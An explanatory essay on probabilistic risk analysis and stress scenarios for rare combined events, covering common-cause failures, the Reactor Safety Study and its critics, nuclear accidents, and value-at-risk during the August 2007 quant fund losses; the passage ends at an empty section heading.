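# Probabilistic risk analysis and stress scenarios for rare combined events in finance and AI

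## Two ways to study rare disasters

Probabilistic analysis and scenario exploration are two ways to study disasters that happen only when several unlikely events coincide. Probabilistic analysis includes any method whose main output is a probability, such as the yearly chance that a reactor core melts, or a distribution of losses. Scenario exploration includes any method that constructs or searches for damaging combinations of events, whether or not it assigns them probabilities. Nuclear engineers and bank supervisors have used both approaches for decades, and AI developers have begun to borrow from these methods.

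Both traditions study combined events, meaning two or more events that do far more damage together than each would alone. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2025) gives the example of three storms that converged off the coast of Maine and did much more damage than they would have one after another. Most boats stayed ashore, as the US Coast Guard had advised, but one went to sea and sank with its crew.

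### What can happen, how likely is it, how bad is it

The usual starting point for defining risk is Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), published in the first issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*. They argued that anyone who analyses a risk is answering three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each answer to the first question is a scenario *s*, with a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. The risk is the complete list of these triplets (*s*, *p*, *x*). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still uses the three questions as its official definition of risk, and its *Probabilistic risk analysis* entry describes the method as a systematic way of answering them for a complex system.

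Keeping the whole list matters because the common shortcut of multiplying probability by damage and adding the results hides how large and how likely the worst loss is. For example, a firm might face three possible accidents in a year, at most one of which can happen. One costs $1 million and has a 1 in 10 chance, another costs $10 million and has a 1 in 100 chance, and the worst costs $1 billion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Each adds $100,000 to the average yearly loss, for a total of $300,000. A second firm that loses exactly $300,000 every year has the same average but no chance of a ruinous $1 billion loss.

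Kaplan and Garrick solve this by sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up the probabilities, starting with the worst. For the first firm, the chance of losing at least $1 billion is 1 in 10,000, the chance of losing at least $10 million is just over 1 in 100, and the chance of losing at least $1 million is about 11 in 100. Plotting these points gives a risk curve. The far end of the curve, where losses are extreme and rare, is called the tail. Paté-Cornell insists that analysts include the tail even where the probabilities look negligible, because people who left out a rare scenario have defended themselves after the disaster by saying it was too unlikely to consider.

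Kaplan and Garrick distinguish probability from frequency. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, while a probability is a degree of belief. They use a lottery to give this belief a scale. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a ticket numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. An analyst can therefore put a number on a one-off event, even one that has never happened. Because that number can only be as good as the knowledge behind it, Kaplan and Garrick replace the single risk curve with a family of curves that shows the analyst's uncertainty about the frequencies. They held that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same family of curves. In practice, experts rarely share all their evidence, and they often disagree about how much it is worth.

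### Scenarios without probabilities

In a footnote, Kaplan and Garrick remove the probability from each triplet and call the remaining list of scenario and damage pairs a hazard. Much of scenario exploration works with such lists. It describes what can happen and how bad it would be, and may leave the likelihood open.

A stress test calculates what a stated severe scenario would do to a firm or system. A bank supervisor might specify a deep recession with a fall in house prices and have each bank work out its losses. A reverse stress test fixes the bad outcome first and asks which scenarios would produce it. Possible starting outcomes include insolvency and the breach of a regulatory ratio, according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's standards on the BIS website. In 2026 the European Central Bank had 110 banks each design a geopolitical scenario that would cut their main capital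 ratio by three percentage points, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB finds banks can model geopolitical shocks but gaps remain* (2026).

Working backwards from failure tends to lead to combined events. In the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's 2024 reverse stress test, several banks concluded that they were most likely to fall below their minimum capital because of a combination of events, and apparently not because of a single recession like those in ordinary stress tests.

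A bank can always name a catastrophe large enough to ruin it, so a reverse stress test still has to limit which scenarios count. It does this by considering only plausible ones. People may judge how believable a scenario is, or a formula may measure its distance from normal conditions. Plausibility helps rule out far-fetched scenarios, as a probability would, but it isn't a probability, so two scenarios can seem equally believable even when one is ten times as likely as the other.

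Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that risk modelling should combine building scenarios with estimating their likelihood and severity. In their view, estimates alone give an incomplete picture, and scenarios alone cannot support real trade-offs. The claim about scenarios is too strong for some purposes. A supervisor who wants to know whether a bank could survive a repeat of a past crash doesn't need a probability for the crash. But if the bank would need another $5 billion of capital to survive, somebody has to decide whether the protection is worth the cost, and that depends on how likely they think the crash is, even if they never write down a probability.

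### Why multiplying goes wrong

The hardest part of estimating the chance of a combined event is accounting for dependence, the tendency of events to occur together. The probability that both A and B happen is p(A) × p(B given A), where p(B given A) is the chance of B once A has happened. An analyst can multiply the separate probabilities, p(A) × p(B), only if A does not change the chance of B.

Suppose a plant has three safeguards, any one of which can prevent an accident, and each fails 1 in 100 times it is needed. If they fail independently, the probability that all three fail together is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million.

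Now suppose that on 1 occasion in 1,000 a single event, such as a flood in the room that houses all three, disables the lot. Each safeguard still fails 1 time in 100 overall, so the flood accounts for a tenth of each one's failures, and ordinary independent faults account for the rest. All three now fail together about once in 1,000 occasions, because the flood alone is enough. The independent faults add less than one in a million. The rule above shows where the factor of a thousand comes from:

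| | Independent failures | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One safeguard fails | 1% | 1% |
| Another fails, given that one has | 1% | about 11% |
| The last fails, given that two have | 1% | about 93% |
| All three fail | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

An engineer who tested each safeguard separately would find the same 1% failure rate in both plants. Adding a fourth safeguard in the same room would cut the chance that all of them fail from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 million in the independent plant, but leave it at about 1 in 1,000 in the other.

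The flood is a common cause, a single event or flaw that makes several supposedly separate parts fail together. The NRC treats common-cause failure as a special form of dependent failure and traces it to what the parts share, such as a manufacturer, an environment or a maintenance routine. Engineers can include these links in a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident, but only if they know the links exist.

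Such failures happen in real plants. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a database that pools experience from countries operating 202 nuclear units, about 48% of the world's total. It holds 2,197 events in which a shared cause damaged or disabled two or more similar components. In 173 of them, every redundant component in the group failed at once. The data cover 209,430 group-years, where one group-year is one set of similar components observed for one year, so a complete failure occurred about once in 1,200 group-years. For diesel generators, which supply emergency power, the rate was about once in 200. These are yearly rates for groups of different sizes, so they are not directly comparable with the 1 in 1,000 of the example, but they show that total failure of a redundant group is a practical concern. Chatri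 and colleagues also report that the main causes of complete failures were human actions in design or operation, which a list of the plant's hardware would not show, rather than manufacturing defects.

Financial firms can fail from common causes too, such as a shared lender or pricing model. One firm's failure can also cause another's. When a fund sells assets in a hurry, it pushes prices down, so other holders of those assets take losses and some of them have to sell as well. Systemic risk is the risk that distress spreads in this way until a whole system stops working. This dependence between firms arises during the crisis itself, so records from calm years may contain little evidence of it.

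### Perfect storms and black swans

"Perfect storm" and "black swan" are metaphors for different kinds of rare disaster. A perfect storm is a rare conjunction of known events, while a black swan, a phrase popularized by the writer Nassim Taleb, is an event that nobody had conceived of. Paté-Cornell (2012), in *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"*, links perfect storms to aleatory uncertainty, or randomness, such as the unknown result of the next throw of a perfectly balanced die. She links black swans to epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the die is balanced or even how many faces it has. She criticizes industry and government for using both metaphors as excuses to wait for an accident before acting.

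Both probabilistic analysis and scenario exploration can be used to study perfect storms, which are rare combinations of known events. Probabilistic analysis can estimate how often each event occurs and how strongly the events are correlated, though the second estimate is usually much less reliable. Scenario exploration can combine the events and calculate the damage without determining how often they coincide. With either method, someone has to think of combining the events or build a search that will.

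Black swans are harder to analyze because any list of scenarios is finite and may omit the dangerous one, as critics of nuclear risk studies pointed out early. Kaplan and Garrick conceded that the list is never complete, but replied that the same limitation applies to the alternatives to building reactors. That is fair, but an unfamiliar technology probably has more missing scenarios than a familiar one. Kaplan and Garrick also proposed adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability from the available evidence, mainly the fact that no such scenario has occurred yet.

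Under that proposal, 1,000 plant-years without a surprise would set only a weak limit on the risk. If the true rate were 3 surprises per 1,000 plant-years, a record with none would still occur about 5% of the time. Such a record therefore cannot comfortably exclude a yearly risk of 1 in 500, which is enormous by the standards of reactor safety. Kaplan and Garrick also note that when a surprise does occur, analysts move it from "other" to the list of known scenarios. The "other" category therefore keeps a clean record however many surprises there have been. How often earlier lists turned out to be incomplete would be better evidence. Even a sound probability for "other" would not describe the damage.

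Scenario exploration cannot describe an event nobody has imagined either, but a reverse stress test comes a little closer to being useful against one because it starts from the loss. If a bank learns that losing a tenth of its assets would close it, that remains true whatever the cause, even one nobody has thought of. Automated searches can also find combinations that no person had proposed, as long as the simulation already includes their components.

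Many disasters that people call black swans gave some warning. Paté-Cornell writes that several near misses preceded BP's 2010 accident in the Gulf of Mexico, and that the crew hoped the well would not fail catastrophically on their watch because it had not done so yet. In her 2012 paper, she recommends monitoring such precursors, strengthening the system and preparing a response. She also cautions that quantifying a risk does not predict an accident.

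### Questions to ask of any analysis

The same two questions apply to a reactor study, a bank's trading model and an estimate of what an AI system might help a hacker do. The first is where the scenarios came from. Past data, engineering diagrams, a committee and a computer search each leave out different things, and an event missed at this stage will usually stay missing. The second is how the analysts handled dependence, which changed the answer by a factor of a thousand in the three-safeguards example.

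For rare events, checking the result is often close to impossible. Suppose engineers test the three safeguards together once a month for ten years. They have an 89% chance of seeing no joint failure if its true probability is 1 in 1,000 per test, and they will almost certainly see none if it is 1 in a million. Ten years without a joint failure therefore barely help to tell the two plants apart. This leaves a lot of room for model error, the possibility that the model behind an estimate is wrong, and a very small probability from a wrong model can be worse than no estimate.

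Finally, how accurate a risk analysis must be depends on the decision it serves. Kaplan and Garrick treated risk analysis as an input to a choice between options, each with its own costs and benefits, and held that no risk is acceptable in isolation. An engineer choosing between two pump designs may need only to know which is safer, so an error common to both estimates may not affect the choice. A regulator deciding whether to license the plant at all has to rely on the risk estimate itself.

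## The Reactor Safety Study: adding up the ways a plant can fail

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published an upper limit on the damage a large reactor accident could do. It gave no probability for such an accident because nobody thought it was possible to estimate one. Fifteen years later the Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to make that estimate. His team spent three years and about $4 million on the work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400.

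The accident that mattered most was a core melt. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and if cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and can release radioactivity. No US commercial reactor of the type under study had melted, but these reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), too short a record to show that melts are rare. Rasmussen's team therefore broke the accident into smaller failures for which data existed, such as a pump failing to start, and combined them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, call this the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees, the two diagrams that probabilistic risk assessment still relies on.

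### From one failure to a melted core

An analyst begins an event tree with something going wrong and follows it forward. Take a plant, with invented numbers, that loses power from the grid once in ten years on average. Emergency generators should then start and run the electric cooling pumps. The plant also has a cooling pump driven by the reactor's own steam. If the generators work, the two kinds of pump back each other up, and cooling fails only 1 time in 100,000. If the generators fail, which happens 1 time in 2,000, the steam pump is on its own and fails 1 time in 20. That gives four paths:

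| Emergency power | Cooling | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Safe | about 1 in 10 |
| Works | Fails | Core melt | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Fails | Works | Safe | about 1 in 21,000 |
| Fails | Fails | Core melt | 1/10 × 1/2,000 × 1/20 = 1 in 400,000 |

Each loss of power follows only one path, so the analyst can add the two melt frequencies. The total is 3.5 in a million per year, or about 1 in 290,000.

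The 1 in 2,000 for the generators comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. The analyst writes the unwanted event, "no emergency power", at the top and lists the possible causes below it. Under an OR gate any one of the causes is enough, while an AND gate requires all of them. Suppose the plant has two diesel generators, either of which can carry the load, and one battery that starts both. Emergency power fails if the battery fails OR if diesel A AND diesel B fail.

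A cut set is any group of failures that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if every member is necessary. This tree has two minimal cut sets, the battery alone and the pair of diesels. (The battery plus diesel A is also a cut set, but it isn't minimal because the battery alone is enough.) If the battery fails 1 time in 10,000 and each diesel 1 time in 50, the probabilities of the two minimal cut sets add up to 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. Adding them slightly overcounts, because both could happen at once, but the error is only 4 in 100 million.

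Cut sets also reveal parts that different systems share. Suppose the steam pump's controls run off the same battery. A dead battery then disables the generators and the steam pump together, and the last path in the table has a frequency of 0.1 × (0.0001 + 0.0004 × 0.05), or 12 in a million per year, almost five times the earlier figure. An analyst who multiplied the failure rates of the two systems would miss this increase.

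Rasmussen's team did this for thousands of paths and added up the probabilities of those that ended in a core melt. They arrived at one in 20,000 reactor-years, or a 1 in 200 chance each year for a fleet of 100 reactors. To estimate deaths, they used 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and number of people nearby. They estimated the chance of an accident with at least 1,000 early deaths at 1 in 100 million per reactor-year, and that of their worst case, with 3,300 early deaths, at about 1 in a billion. According to the executive summary, 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor was. The team judged its accident probabilities to be accurate to within a factor of five.

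### Allowing for shared causes

The calculation above treats the two diesels as independent, which real ones may not be. A simple correction is the beta factor, which the engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the mid-1970s. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause that disables the whole group. If each component fails with probability Q, then for a pair:

P(both fail) = ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

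The first term covers separate faults that coincide, and the second covers the shared cause. In the three-safeguards example, β was 0.1 because a flood accounted for a tenth of each safeguard's failures. With Q at 0.02 and β at 0.05, the probability that both diesels fail together is 0.019² + 0.001, or about 0.0014, more than three times the 0.0004 in the fault tree. Adding a third diesel would cut the risk of losing them all by only about a quarter.

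Engineers estimate β from records of past failures, such as the international database of common-cause events, so they can account for shared causes that nobody has identified at their own plant, provided those causes resemble recorded ones. The formula also assumes that a shared cause always disables the whole group. Later models with more parameters include shared causes that disable only part of the group, such as two components out of three.

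Rasmussen's team used a cruder method. They calculated one probability assuming the components were independent and another assuming they were strongly dependent, then multiplied the two and took the square root.

### The Lewis review

After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a seven-member panel in 1977, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded that event trees and fault trees were sound methods but that much of the study was poorly executed.

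The square-root method drew the harshest criticism. For example, the team used it to estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail. Each rod failed 1 time in 10,000, so assuming the failures were independent gave a low figure of 1 in a trillion. For the high figure, the team assumed that in 1% of the cases where one rod failed, all three did, which gave 1 in a million. The team then multiplied the two figures and took the square root, which gave 1 in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the two figures is about 1 in 2 million, or 500 times as high, and the team had no evidence for preferring its own kind of average.

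Operating experience also pointed to a higher risk from shutdown failures. A test at a German plant of US design had shown that the whole emergency shutdown system was inoperable. One such failure in 659 reactor-years implied that the system would fail about 6 of every 100,000 times it was needed, four to five times the study's estimate.

The panel also objected to the study's handling of fire. In March 1975, a few months before the final version came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled a range of supposedly independent safety systems. Rasmussen's team added an appendix that estimated a 1 in 300 chance that such a fire would melt the core. Four relief valves had stopped working after five and a half hours because their shared tank of compressed air had run empty. The team's calculation treated the time of failure as random and gave a 63% chance that the valves would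 have failed sooner. The panel said the same reasoning would give a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank a 15% chance of going 500 on the next.

Lewis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. Its treatment of common causes probably made them too low. But the study also gave no credit for improvisation by operators, such as those at Browns Ferry who kept water in the reactor with a pump never intended for the purpose, and that omission would tend to make the probabilities too high. The panel was sure, however, that a factor of five understated the uncertainty. The study's team had analysed only two reactors in detail and extended the results to about 100.

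In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable, in a policy statement that its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. The industry side still thought the study had overstated the risk. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, by the contractor Science Applications, judged the study's mean risk most likely too high by a factor of 12, but also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty.

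### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, on 28 March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, though little radioactivity escaped. The pumps feeding water to the steam generators had stopped. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open, so cooling water drained away. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought this meant the valve was shut. They also concluded from another instrument that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, which had started automatically.

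Rasmussen's team deserves credit for finding that small leaks, human errors and transients (disturbances that require a shutdown) contributed heavily to the risk, while regulators were concentrating on the rupture of the largest pipes. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation still didn't reflect this finding.

The study was weaker on what the operators did. Its analysts had mostly modelled people like pumps, as parts that might fail to act when needed. At Three Mile Island the operators throttled a system that was working, for reasons that made sense given what they could see. Analysts can add such mistakes to a tree, but they have to think of them first, and operators can interfere with a plant in far more ways than they can neglect it. There had been a warning in 1977, when operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio made much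 the same mistake with the same kind of valve but caught it in time.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid, and its emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high came over the sea wall and flooded diesel generators, electrical switchboards and some of the batteries. Only one of the site's thirteen diesel generators kept supplying power. The cores of three reactors melted over the following days.

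This kind of accident was familiar too. A loss of grid power followed by a loss of emergency power was among the important sequences in WASH-1400, and it is the last row of the table above. The error was in the probability assigned to it. A beta factor based on ordinary diesel faults does not account for a wave higher than the seawall. The frequency of such waves has to be estimated from geology and historical records, and in 2008 the plant's owner received a calculation that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres. Most assessments also covered one reactor at a time, so they left out causes that could melt three reactors together and leave the same emergency crew to deal with all of them.

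### Counting real meltdowns

By 2011 the world's civilian reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At 1 melt in 20,000, the expected number was 0.7. Jos Lelieveld, Daniel Kunkel and Mark Lawrence (2012), in *Global Risk of Radioactive Fallout After Major Nuclear Reactor Accidents*, counted four, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima, or one in 3,625 reactor-years. They counted only accidents at the top of the international severity scale, which excludes Three Mile Island. Other choices give other rates:

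| What counts | Events | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, with Fukushima as one accident | 2 | 1 in 7,250 |
| The same plus Three Mile Island | 3 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima (Lelieveld and colleagues) | 4 | 1 in 3,625 |
| The same plus Three Mile Island | 5 | 1 in 2,900 |
| The same plus partial melts at Fermi 1 in the US (1966) and Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980) | 8 | 1 in 1,800 |

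All of these are well above 1 in 20,000. If that figure were right for every reactor, the chance of three or more separate accidents by 2011 would be about 4%. The chance of five or more core melts would be about 0.1%, but that calculation wrongly treats the three at Fukushima as independent.

Defenders of the study can fairly object that Rasmussen's team analysed US water-cooled plants, not Soviet graphite reactors like Chernobyl's. US plants of that kind had run for roughly 3,600 reactor-years by 2011, with one core melt. At the study's estimated rate, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 1 in 6, so the American record neither refutes nor confirms the estimate.

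A single average also hides changes over time. Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, ranked accidents by cost to avoid the argument over what counts as a melt. They found that accidents costing more than $20 million had fallen to about 3 per 1,000 reactor-years after Chernobyl, but that Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque (2014), in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi Core Meltdown Changed the Probability of Nuclear Accidents?*, used a model that gives recent years more weight. Fukushima alone raised its estimate of the risk of a melt in the following year tenfold, which makes the estimate a poor check on calculated risks.

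### Missing branches

Rasmussen's team conceded that they couldn't prove their list of accidents complete, but thought they were unlikely to have overlooked one that would significantly change the total. Some members of the Lewis panel thought that missing accident sequences would at most multiply the risk by a small factor, while others had a nagging feeling that something would turn up.

In *Fault Trees*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when part of a fault tree is missing. They showed 93 people a tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and vandalism) and a seventh for everything else. The participants divided 100 starting failures among the seven branches and put an average of 7.8 under "everything else".

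A second group saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, ignition and vandalism. The first group had assigned 39 of the 100 failures to those branches and about 8 to "everything else", so the second group should have put about 47 under "everything else". It put 14 there. A third group saw the tree without the other three named branches and put 23 under "everything else", when it should have put 61. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing.

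Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that some of this came from ambiguous headings. A person who sees no battery branch may file a flat battery under "starting system" without having forgotten about batteries. That probably explains part of the effect. The experiment also tested people reading a finished tree, while a nuclear analyst has to build one. The result is therefore more worrying for peer review, which Lewis and colleagues considered the only way to gain confidence in such a study, because a reviewer who works from the analyst's diagram may overlook the same failures the analyst did.

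### When the analysis itself is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that for very small probabilities the chance of a mistake in the analysis can matter more than the number it produces. Let X be the disaster and A the proposition that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A risk analysis gives only P(X|A), the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. For the worst accident in WASH-1400, that was about 1 in a billion per reactor-year. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the true probability is 1 in 100,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 100 million, which is ten times the original estimate. The total comes to about 1 in 91 million. Refining the original calculation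 would hardly help, because even if it had given zero, the total would still be 1 in 100 million.

The same doubt changes a larger estimate much less. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the study's core-melt estimate of 1 in 20,000 is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the overall probability rises by only about 2%.

P(X|not A) is hard to estimate because nobody has an analysis of what happens if the analysis is wrong. A large enough guess can make any technology look dangerous, and a flawed argument for safety isn't evidence of danger. Still, leaving out the second term means setting it to zero, which is harder to defend than a rough guess. Ord and his co-authors recommend using several independent arguments. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Multiplying the probabilities doesn't work if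 the arguments share a data set or an assumption, just as it doesn't work for diesel generators that share a cause of failure.

### Using the method to rank weaknesses

Many engineers would accept most of this but say the total was never the most useful result. The NRC took that position in 1979. It barred its staff from using the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision, but let them compare accident sequences and alternative designs. In the pressurized-water reactor they studied, Rasmussen's team found that the largest contributor to melt risk was a problem with check valves, which are meant to let water flow only one way. The affected plants had already dealt with it by the time of the Lewis review. That repair made sense whether the true rate of core melts was 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 200,000.

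But errors that affect some entries more than others can reorder a ranking. In the diesel example, two independent diesel faults are four times as likely as a battery failure, so the diesels look like the first thing to improve. With β at 0.05, a shared cause becomes the largest item, ten times as likely as the battery failure, and the money should go into separating the diesels instead of making each one more reliable. In 1975, seven months after the Browns Ferry fire, the Reactor Safety Study rated fire a minor contributor, a result that Lewis and colleagues did not believe. An engineer using the study's list to decide what to fix first would have put fire near the bottom.

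## August 2007: estimating the worst trading loss from past data

Rasmussen's team had almost no core melts to count, so it built its estimate from smaller failures. A trading firm can look up the prices of nearly everything it holds on thousands of past days and use them to estimate directly how much it might lose tomorrow. In the first half of August 2007, several funds with long records of success at this kind of analysis lost between 5% and 30% of their value.

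They were quantitative hedge funds, private funds that use computers to choose trades based on statistical patterns in prices and company accounts. Goldman Sachs ran one of them, and David Viniar, Goldman's finance chief, said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". The standard deviation, written σ, measures how widely returns spread around their average. For a fund with a σ of 1% a day, a 25σ loss would be a quarter of its value in one day.

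### Three days of losses

Hedge funds rarely disclose their trades, so *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulates a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it buys US stocks that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, in equal dollar amounts. Selling short means selling borrowed stock, which makes money if the price falls. Gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market should therefore roughly cancel out.

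The strategy's average return, before trading costs, had shrunk from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007 as more money chased the same patterns. Khandani and Lo inferred that funds had borrowed more to keep their returns up. They assumed $25 of capital for every $100 of purchases and $100 of short sales, which multiplies each gain or loss by four:

| August 2007 | S&P 500 share index | Strategy | Strategy with borrowing |
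|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

A fund that kept its positions all week would have lost about 2%, while one that closed them on Thursday night would have lost more than a quarter of its capital and missed the rebound. Press reports suggest that real funds did similarly badly. One Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by August 8, and Goldman's Global Equity Opportunities fund reportedly lost more than 30% in a week. Hedge funds lost only about 1.4% on average that month, according to the magazine CFO.

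Khandani and Lo proposed that at least one large fund sold its stock portfolio quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Other funds that held many of the same positions lost money as prices moved, and they sold too, pushing prices further. Khandani and Lo (2011), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007? Evidence from Factors and Transactions Data*, traced the main wave of selling to the morning of Monday, August 6. They inferred all of this from simulated trades and called their first account tentative. The Friday rebound supports their explanation, though, because prices would probably not have recovered if investors had learned something lasting about the companies.

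### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a firm expects to exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. If L is the loss and α the confidence level, such as 99%, then:

VaR(α) = the smallest number ℓ for which P(L > ℓ) ≤ 1 − α

Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases:

ES(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from α to 1

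Suppose a trading desk has records for 20 days. On eight of them it lost money: $14 million, $6 million, $4 million, $3 million, $2 million twice and $1 million twice. On the other 12 it broke even or made money. At 90% confidence, losses may exceed VaR on at most two of the 20 days, so VaR is $4 million. Expected shortfall is the average of the two worst losses, $14 million and $6 million, or $10 million.

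If the $14 million loss were $50 million instead, VaR would still be $4 million, but expected shortfall would rise to $28 million. A trader whose bosses watch only VaR can therefore take a bet that usually earns a little but could lose a fortune, as long as the large loss is rare enough not to raise VaR.

### Two estimates from the same 20 days

The figures above come from historical simulation, which treats each past day as an equally likely version of tomorrow. A bank applies the price changes of each past day to the positions it holds now and ranks the results. With 250 days of data, its 99% VaR is the third-largest loss. The method preserves any dependence between price changes on the same day, so if shares and bonds fell together, the simulated portfolio takes both losses. But it assigns zero probability to anything worse than the largest simulated loss.

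The normal-distribution method fits a bell curve instead. If μ is the average loss, z the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds with probability 1 − α, and φ(z) the height of the standard curve at that point, then:

VaR(α) = μ + zσ

ES(α) = μ + σφ(z)/(1 − α)

The desk's average loss is zero and its σ is about $4.5 million. At 90%, z is 1.28, which gives a VaR of $5.8 million and an expected shortfall of $7.9 million. Compared with historical simulation, the bell curve gives a higher VaR but a lower expected shortfall, because it assigns too little probability to losses as large as the $14 million one. Under a bell curve, a loss of that size (3.1σ) would occur about once in 1,000 days, but it occurred within 20 days.

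For a whole portfolio, σ depends heavily on correlation, the degree to which positions gain and lose together. If a portfolio holds 100 uncorrelated positions, each with a σ of $1 million, its σ is $10 million, because most gains and losses offset each other. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the portfolio's σ is $33 million, and a loss of $100 million is a 3σ event instead of a 10σ one. Quantitative funds relied on this offsetting across hundreds of stocks, and it failed when other funds sold the same stocks at the same time.

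### Bad luck or a bad model

How long should a firm expect to wait for a 25σ loss? Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, worked out the answer for a bell curve and 250 trading days a year:

| Loss of at least | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 2σ | 44 trading days |
| 3σ | 3 years |
| 4σ | 126 years |
| 5σ | 14,000 years |
| 7σ | 3 billion years |
| 10σ | 5 × 10²⁰ years |
| 25σ | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

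Some commentators had estimated the wait for a 25σ day at 100,000 years, which is too short by a factor of about 10¹³⁰. The correct figure is about 10¹³⁵ years, far longer than the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years.

A wrong model is a better explanation for Goldman's losses than that much bad luck. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) makes the same point about Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 and whose partners blamed a 10σ event. Suppose a manager is 99.9999% sure that losses follow a bell curve, and thinks a loss of that size would otherwise happen once in 1,000 years. After one such loss, the probability that the bell curve was right is about 1 in 500 billion.

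An obvious objection is that real losses have fat tails, meaning that extreme ones are much more common than a bell curve implies. Under Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a fat-tailed curve that analysts often use for daily returns, a 25σ loss comes about once in 300 years, which would be ordinary bad luck. Dowd and colleagues dismiss the objection too quickly, arguing in a footnote that moving the decimal point 100 places would make no practical difference.

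But fat tails don't explain several such days in a row. If the days were independent, the same curve would produce two consecutive 25σ losses only about once in 20 million years. Viniar's remark is therefore evidence against both the bell curve and the assumption that each day is independent of the last. The physicist Didier Sornette found problems with both assumptions in *Critical Market Crashes*, where he examined the four-day fall of October 1987 that took 30.7% off the Dow Jones index. He calculated a probability of about 1 in 10²³ by treating the days as independent and using a curve with a somewhat fatter tail than the normal. On that curve, the last day's fall of 22.6% alone has a probability of 3 in 10¹⁶, so the tail was much too thin even for one day.

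The σ in the calculation is also an estimate. Using their strategy's 2006 σ of 0.52% a day, Khandani and Lo put its three-day loss at 7.6σ, which has a probability of about 1 in 70 trillion under a bell curve. But the same strategy had a σ of 1.68% in 2000, and by that measure the loss was only 2.4σ, or about 1 in 110. A firm that had sized its bets for conditions like those of 2000 would have held positions about a third as large, but it would also have earned about a third as much in the calm years, so firms have a strong reason not to size their bets this way.

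### Extrapolating beyond the worst loss on record

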